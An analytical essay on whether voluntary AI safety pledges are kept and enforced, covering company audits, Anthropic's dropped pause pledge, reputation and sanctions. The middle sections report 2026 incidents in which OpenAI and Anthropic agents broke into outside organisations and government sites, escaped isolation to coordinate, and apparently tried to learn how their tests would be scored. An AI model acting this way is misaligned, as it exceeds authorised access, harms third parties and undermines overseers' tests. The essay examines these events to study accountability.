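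This result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint to hold back. If it were above 10, the game would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. A leader who thinks that engineers will probably keep the system under control, or that rivals won't dare to attack, would put the payoff higher and so faces a different game from the one in the paper. One of the paper's examples shows how little it takes for a state to race when trust is missing. If the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, a government that cares only about national survival goes ahead.

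It is also slightly misleading to say that such a treaty needs no enforcement, because the payoffs already include a penalty, the risk of being attacked. Katzke and Futerman write that the prospect of war may be "enforcement enough", and fear of attack is one reason racing alone is so unattractive. This penalty has to be credible like any other, because a state that doubts its rivals' readiness to strike will value racing alone more highly.

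Their strongest reply is that leaders who doubt the danger are mistaken and need to be informed. That may well be true, but leaders will decide whether to keep a treaty based on what they believe at the time. An American president who promises not to slow AI development does not seem to think that winning the race would be almost as bad as losing it.

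## Have voluntary AI safety pledges been kept?

Companies have mostly kept the less burdensome parts of their AI safety pledges, but they have missed, diluted or withdrawn many of the parts that might one day stop them from releasing a model. Two sets of pledges are old enough to check in detail: the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, and the promise made at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework. Neither set included a penalty for breaking it, so both also test how well pledges work without one.

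### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. Seven companies had signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

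The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got more than two of the three points. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, and its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies, with at most two points each, could not have brought the average above 21 per cent.

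Rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities were the next weakest area. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) covered every risk listed in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

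By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. That promise is shallow, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. The highest average score, 92.2 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies make no models that generate them, and most of those companies got the points automatically.

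These scores measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. A zero means that the researchers found too little of it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might guard its weights well but not say so, perhaps because publishing the details would help a thief. A point shows only that a company described a practice, which may not work. Wang and colleagues also gave credit when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

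Public documents also cannot show what a company would have done if it had never signed. The audit does establish that an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. This is a serious problem for enforcement, because nobody can penalise a breach that they cannot distinguish from a company not disclosing what it did.

### The Seoul promise and the quality of the frameworks

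The Seoul promise is much easier to check. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks who has done so in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed seven signatories without a framework, including Nvidia, and xAI had published only a draft.

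Four more companies later joined the original 16, and by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had kept their promise to write and publish a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

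At least two of the others were still in breach in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed at Seoul but had no published framework. Breaches of AI pledges are rarely as clear as these, where named signatories failed to publish a document by a fixed date.

Some companies published frameworks that did not follow through on the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Cohere's framework had neither.

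In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 companies' documents for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

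That is a harsh standard for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much better frameworks were already possible. The grades apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The most important finding for enforcement is that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them.

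The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, publishes an index that covers a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
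| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

(One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its results table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

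A poor grade doesn't prove that a company broke a pledge, because some indicators cover things the companies never promised, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The reviewers also chose their own weightings, and the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves. But one finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest overall grades, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

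### How companies weaken a pledge without breaking it

The easiest way to keep a pledge is to make it vague. In the White House commitments, companies committed to "advancing privacy", which almost any privacy measure would satisfy. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, so a company can keep that promise by considering a pause and then carrying on.

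Narrow scope has a similar effect. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. On a strict reading, a signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4 had no obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's best existing model.

A company that sets its own thresholds also decides whether it has crossed them, and the science is often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, says that some of its models clearly approached its thresholds but that no test could establish whether they had crossed them. It says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A less careful company could use the same uncertainty to justify proceeding without them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model, but the company's leadership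 can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had such a clause since April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' systems already pose. It must acknowledge the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developers'. The clause doesn't remove the conditions for halting development, which METR still found in the framework. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions for an adjustment.

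Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could gradually weaken standards across the industry. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, for example, OpenAI could lower its own to a level slightly above them, and a company with a similar clause could then treat both as the new baseline.

A conditional promise can still be sensible, as it is in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. A clause like OpenAI's might deter a rival from cutting corners if the rival valued OpenAI's caution enough to stay cautious itself. But a rival that sees safeguards mainly as a burden would lose little if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards.

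Finally, a company can revise its pledge. Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. This appears to cover even the promise to stop at a threshold, which is one of the steps the provision lists. A signatory that weakens the promise and publicly explains why can therefore argue that it is still complying. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments with no clear justification, which are harder to defend under the Seoul text than revisions that a company openly explains.

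### Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known open retreat from a voluntary safety pledge. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first major framework of its kind, and the company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

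Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, call it the most significant update so far. The new policy sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but it describes the goals as public targets and not "hard commitments". It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

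Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers describes the replacement as a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Under version 3.2, issued in April, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its capabilities and safeguards with competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve.

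One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change is that it is unsure whether its models have crossed the thresholds. They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty weakens Anthropic's case when it asks governments and other companies to act. Another reason it gives is that governments have moved slowly and now prioritize competitiveness and growth.

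Its remaining reason is that a single company may be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says that defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them would have undermined the policy's intent.

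The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic (2026) also says on its policy page that risk governance should be "iterative".

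But the same insider admits that it was easy to think Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably, and that the company is responsible for that impression. One critic replies, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company accountable to it.

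The insider is probably right that Anthropic did not break the written terms, because it changed the policy before the higher safety levels applied. But the critics are right about how the change affected the pledge. The old policy called for a pause when safety work could not keep up with capabilities. Anthropic says it may be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, which is almost exactly the situation the pause was meant for. Outsiders can rely very little on a promise that a company can withdraw as that situation approaches.

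The best reply is that a pause by one careful company would achieve little if less careful rivals kept going, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma between states. If so, Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally was never very credible, and version 3.0 changed the policy to match what the company would have done anyway. That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also means the old one gave the public false assurance for more than two years.

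Later calls for restraint include the same condition. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. Neither offered to stop first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance.

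### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work a few months later, after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

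In September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI went further and decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

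Neither company would have faced a penalty under an international pledge if it had not paused. The closest equivalent was a California law that allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, who add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to have determined whether either company paused. The pauses are therefore evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves without much outside compulsion.

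These cases are weaker evidence that pledges caused the restraint. Anthropic is the more revealing case because it paused some work in August, six months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. That promise was therefore not the reason for the pause.

OpenAI's conduct fits its pledge better. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, for a model that has reached or is expected to reach the "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is roughly what the framework prescribes, but OpenAI had learned in July that its agents had probably attacked another company,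 which gave it a pressing reason to tighten its controls even without a framework. On 3 September, two days after it classed Astra as Critical, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The framework permits this if OpenAI itself judges the safeguards good enough.

Self-interest explains most of the pattern. A model that breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits, frighten customers and attract investigators, and a company that can't control its agents may also have reason to fear for its own network. The companies had also just seen a government stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, on national security grounds, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Neither measure punished a broken pledge, but a company could reasonably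 prefer a pause it controls to one officials impose.

This explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any behavior. Even a company that gives up a lot to keep its word may be protecting its reputation. A more decisive test would be whether a company stops at its own threshold before anything has gone wrong, while a competitor is about to overtake it. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had already suffered the consequences of its agents' abilities being used on the wrong targets.

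The evidence that pledges matter is better for pledges that are easier to keep. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and that it activated the corresponding safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific change made to satisfy a rule it had already written. Anthropic also says that it could make the change alone and at reasonable cost. The September pause at OpenAI was much more demanding. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This left OpenAI to decide when the pause should end.

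## Does a damaged reputation punish a broken AI pledge?

A company or government that breaks an AI safety pledge can lose other people's trust even if the pledge names no penalty. That loss matters if it needs them to believe its next promise. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, says one reason states obey international law without being forced to is that a reputation for compliance makes their promises credible. As Thompson explains, Guzman's wider theory also includes reciprocity, where others stop cooperating in return, and retaliation, where they set out to punish the violator. Reputation can work even through parties the breach didn't harm, because they too learn something about the violator.

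Suppose reliable companies keep 95 per cent of their promises and unreliable ones keep 50 per cent. If others think a company has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable, they see an 86 per cent chance that it will keep a given promise. If it then openly breaks one, the chance that it is reliable falls to 0.04/0.14, or about 29 per cent, and the chance that it will keep its next promise falls to 63 per cent. If the other side gains 10 from a deal when the company keeps its word and loses 10 when it doesn't, the deal's expected value to the other side drops from 7.2 to about 2.6. The other side will want better terms, such as inspections or money up front, or it will refuse the deal.

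### One reputation or several?

That example assumes every broken promise is equally informative about every other promise. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt this. States often keep their word in one field and break it in another, and other governments would be foolish to ignore the difference. Downs and Jones attribute this inconsistency to changes in the burden of compliance. A mild recession, for example, might make it harder for a state to repay its loans without affecting its ability to comply with a pesticide agreement.

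On their account, a breach should lower trust only in agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. If a state breaks an agreement worth 10 to it, its partners learn that compliance had come to cost it more than 10. A partner whose agreement is worth 4 to that state and is exposed to the same cost should worry, but one whose agreement is worth 50 has much less reason to.

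This weakens the case for relying on reputation to enforce AI safety pledges. A developer's commercial contracts are worth far more to it than a voluntary pledge. Competition may lead it to cut short a safety evaluation, but gives it no reason to stop serving its customers. A bank that uses the developer's models could therefore sensibly consider its safety promises weak and still consider its service dependable.

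Downs and Jones also distinguish reputational penalties from coercion. When the United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights, it was using trade as leverage. It did not expect China's human rights record to make China an unreliable trading partner. Downs and Jones found virtually no examples in the literature of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in every other.

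Cole and Kehoe (1997) make a theoretical case for the opposite view in *Models of Sovereign Debt*. An earlier result held that a government's reputation as a borrower can't by itself support lending if the government can earn the market return by saving abroad. Cole and Kehoe show that reputation can support large debts if a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship loses trust in others too. But their model assumes that distrust spreads, which is the point in dispute.

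The harm to an AI company's reputation probably depends on what the breach reveals. If a company misses a deadline for publishing a document, others learn little about its honesty. If it hides a dangerous test result, customers and regulators have reason to doubt other things it tells them. Downs and Jones also make an exception for new states and new regimes, which have short records and more reason to protect them. AI developers are young too, though their records are growing quickly.

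### Evidence from debts and currency controls

The longest record of how reputation affects governments comes from their borrowing. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, uses three centuries of international debt to test a theory of how governments acquire reputations among investors. He argues that concern for reputation sustains lending and repayment, and that a government's standing rises or falls when it acts contrary to investors' expectations. Countries that default often lose access to credit for years, although estimates of how long vary widely.

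Debt is unusually well suited to enforcement by reputation. A missed payment is hard to hide, the contract states the sum and the date, and lenders care about their money and can lend it to somebody else. For reputation to punish a broken AI pledge, the breach must likewise be public, the promise must be clear, and the audience must care and be able to take its business or cooperation elsewhere.

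Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty is a closer parallel to a safety pledge. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes violators. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. After controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted the article and a 69 per cent chance if it had. The effect of acceptance peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

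Simmons attributes compliance to markets rather than the IMF. Among countries that had accepted the article, those with a strong domestic rule of law, and so more reputation to lose, complied more often. Countries were also much more likely to break the rule when their neighbours did. She suggests that investors learn little about a government from a breach when its neighbours are breaking the rule too, and that punishing many violators at once is expensive.

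That second finding is a problem for AI pledges. Several leading developers have backed away from their promises to pause, so a customer who disapproves cannot easily single out one of them.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the treaty had a smaller effect. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so nobody can tell what the drug did. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. Von Stein therefore modelled both the decision to sign and behaviour afterwards, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies. On her estimates, the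 treaty made a country about 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect after that. She attributes between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect to selection.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that don't intend to comply stay out, and those that join try harder to comply when it becomes inconvenient, because they have staked their reputations on it. Some may even start complying early for that reason. Simmons and Hopkins also object to von Stein's statistics. When they kept her other modelling choices, allowing for selection on unmeasured factors reduced the first-year effect only from about 14 points to about 10. Much of the remaining gap came from choices such as how to account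 for time. When they instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories, the effect was close to Simmons's original estimate.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger case about how much selection explains. But estimates of the treaty's lasting effect depend heavily on the statistical method, so the safest reading is that the commitment helped for a year or two. The case for AI pledges is weaker. Because the IMF had an informal entry test, a signature revealed something about a country's policy. At Seoul, companies signed first and promised to write their safety frameworks later, so signing revealed little about which of them would write one.

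### Who disclosed the 2026 break-ins?

Few AI safety failures have drawn as much public attention as the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, so they are a good case for studying how much a damaged reputation hurts a company.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

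On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

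Meta and Google instead made announcements about product releases, which can't show whether either company's agents behaved better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

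The break-ins became public partly because a victim noticed and partly because the companies chose to disclose them. A reputational penalty gives companies a reason to keep such cases quiet, and a company that looks hard for incidents and admits them can end up with a worse reputation than one that doesn't look. States can hide breaches even more easily. If a military let an AI system choose targets without a human decision, other governments might never find out.

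### Did the break-ins violate a pledge?

None of the international texts that existed that summer clearly prohibited what the agents did. An intrusion during a test does not obviously cross the risk thresholds that the Seoul signatories set for themselves. The White House Accord covers unintended hacking, but the companies signed it only after the disclosures. The break-ins may well have been negligent or unlawful, but that would not by itself mean that the companies broke a promise.

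Vague wording weakens a reputational penalty even when everyone knows what happened. In the earlier example, suppose the promise is so loose that reliable companies appear to break it 40 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 50 per cent. An apparent breach lowers the chance that a company is reliable from 80 per cent to only 76 per cent. The unpublished Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions has the same defect.

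The clearest broken pledges were less dramatic. Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, yet Mistral was still allowed to sign the Paris declaration in November. Signing a voluntary text is a small privilege, so this doesn't prove that missing the deadline never harmed Mistral. But if governments had begun to trust its promises less, the signing was an obvious occasion to ask for more than another promise.

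### Who cared, and what did they do?

Politicians and regulators did react. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, which Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) ties directly to the attack. This inquiry is the clearest consequence of the break-ins.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to classify as a reputational penalty. An official at the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. So the disclosure can't have started the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

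On 5 October the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees at a hearing on AI risk, KSAT reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The hearing came after the break-ins but covered much more than them, so it can't be treated simply as a response to them. Neither can the departure of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September. NDTV reports that he warned AI could kill all humans, which would be a reason to leave an AI company even if its agents had not hacked anyone.

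Official inquiries are also closer to what Downs and Jones call coercion than to a reputational penalty. A senator can demand documents even from a company he trusts, and national law, rather than the company's reputation, determines whether an inquiry ends in a fine or an order.

When a state breaks an AI pledge, its rivals' reaction may matter most. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that violating a security commitment makes a state less appealing as a treaty partner and also signals a threatening lack of restraint. If that is right, a government caught breaking a promise about military AI could alarm countries that had no stake in the promise. This alarm is probably the strongest reputational penalty for breaking an AI pledge, but it could backfire if those countries speed up their own military projects in response.

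### Could customers and partners go elsewhere?

Reported revenue shows no sign that customers punished OpenAI by leaving in large numbers. In mid-August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion. Less than seven weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reported a figure close to $70 billion. The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, and the true increase may be smaller.

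OpenAI also sought a higher valuation. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The higher figure is a target rather than the result of a completed sale, and the March valuation predates the Hugging Face attack by four months. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) covers Anthropic only to the end of July, when the company had just disclosed its first break-ins, so it doesn't show how customers responded.

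The incidents may still have done commercial damage. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and its revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents. But any loss was too small to stop the growth.

Customers had little reason to leave OpenAI over safety, because Anthropic, one obvious alternative, had break-ins of its own. Much as in Simmons's regions, a failure that several competitors share doesn't make any of them stand out. Some buyers may also have taken the attacks as proof that the agents were capable.

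Governments face a similar problem with the United States and China. A country that depends on American chips and models can't easily stop dealing with Washington, even if Washington breaks an AI pledge. Downs and Jones add that reputation protects powerful states more than weak ones in agreements such as trade deals, where a party can withhold the benefits from a particular partner. Breaking a promise to a valuable partner suggests that promises to less valuable ones are also at risk, but the reverse does not hold. If the United States broke an AI agreement with Norway, Japan would learn fairly little about how safe its own agreement with the United States was.

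Lost trust may still have led the companies to make concessions. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Reputation theory predicts concessions like this from a company that is trusted less than before. But Amodei proposed the evaluators as one of three steps for controlling the pace of AI development, so the break-ins may have been only part of the reason.

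## Which penalties have worked in other international agreements?

Governments enforcing trade, arms control and environmental agreements have tried penalties much heavier than a damaged reputation, with very mixed results.

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that tried to measure what treaties achieved, and pooled the results of 82. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects.

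Of the four design features the team compared in the other treaties, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion from treaty bodies, showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for AI, because the few AI commitments with any compliance mechanism rely on reports and auditors.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement mechanisms. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to give penalties to, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, much as von Stein argued about the IMF's Article VIII. The review also had to compare very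 different outcomes using the Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a study distinguishes an effect from chance, so a small effect in a huge sample can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Some treaties showed no effect because nobody had studied them rigorously. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, so it offers little direct guidance on a pact between the United States and China.

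One result suggests that something other than penalties may explain some of the effects of treaties. Treaties showed larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force, although a treaty's penalties normally apply only once it is in force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave.

Governments can enforce trade treaties by retaliating in kind, which probably wouldn't work for AI treaties. As *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains, members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, and one member can bring a claim against another that breaks its promise. The injured member may eventually withdraw concessions of its own. But a government that answered a rival's reckless training run with one of its own would add to the danger. Breaches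 of an AI treaty therefore need a different penalty, and governments usually turn to economic sanctions.

### How often do sanctions work?

Estimates of how often economic sanctions succeed range from about 4 per cent to 56 per cent, largely because researchers disagree about what counts as a sanction or a success. The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose third edition analyses 174 episodes. In the 1990 edition, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged sanctions successful in 40 of 115 cases, or about a third.

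Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He thought the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions. Six weren't economic sanctions by his definition, which excludes trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

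Pape asked whether sanctions work by themselves. A government enforcing a treaty may not care whether its sanctions succeeded alone or because the target also feared an attack. But even counting the 18 cases involving force as successes brings his total to only 23, or one case in five.

Both counts largely omit disputes that ended before anyone imposed sanctions. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 567 involved only threats. The target gave in, wholly or partly, in 384 cases, which is 27 per cent of the total and 37.5 per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as well raises the number of successes to 576, or 41 per cent of all cases and 56 per cent of those with a known outcome. Threats alone produced 262 of these successes.

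These figures are probably too optimistic for AI. Nearly half the cases were purely about trade, where the stakes are lower than in a contest over a technology that governments consider vital to their security. Threats also often come to nothing. In roughly 300 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, either the target didn't yield and the sender didn't act, or the outcome is unknown.

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the findings of the most comprehensive sanctions database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. About 40 per cent of the 455 cases that aimed to defend human rights ended in total or partial success, and about as many are still in force. The database takes its outcomes from public documents and the announcements of the governments that imposed the sanctions, and these governments may call a policy successful when they have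 simply tired of it.

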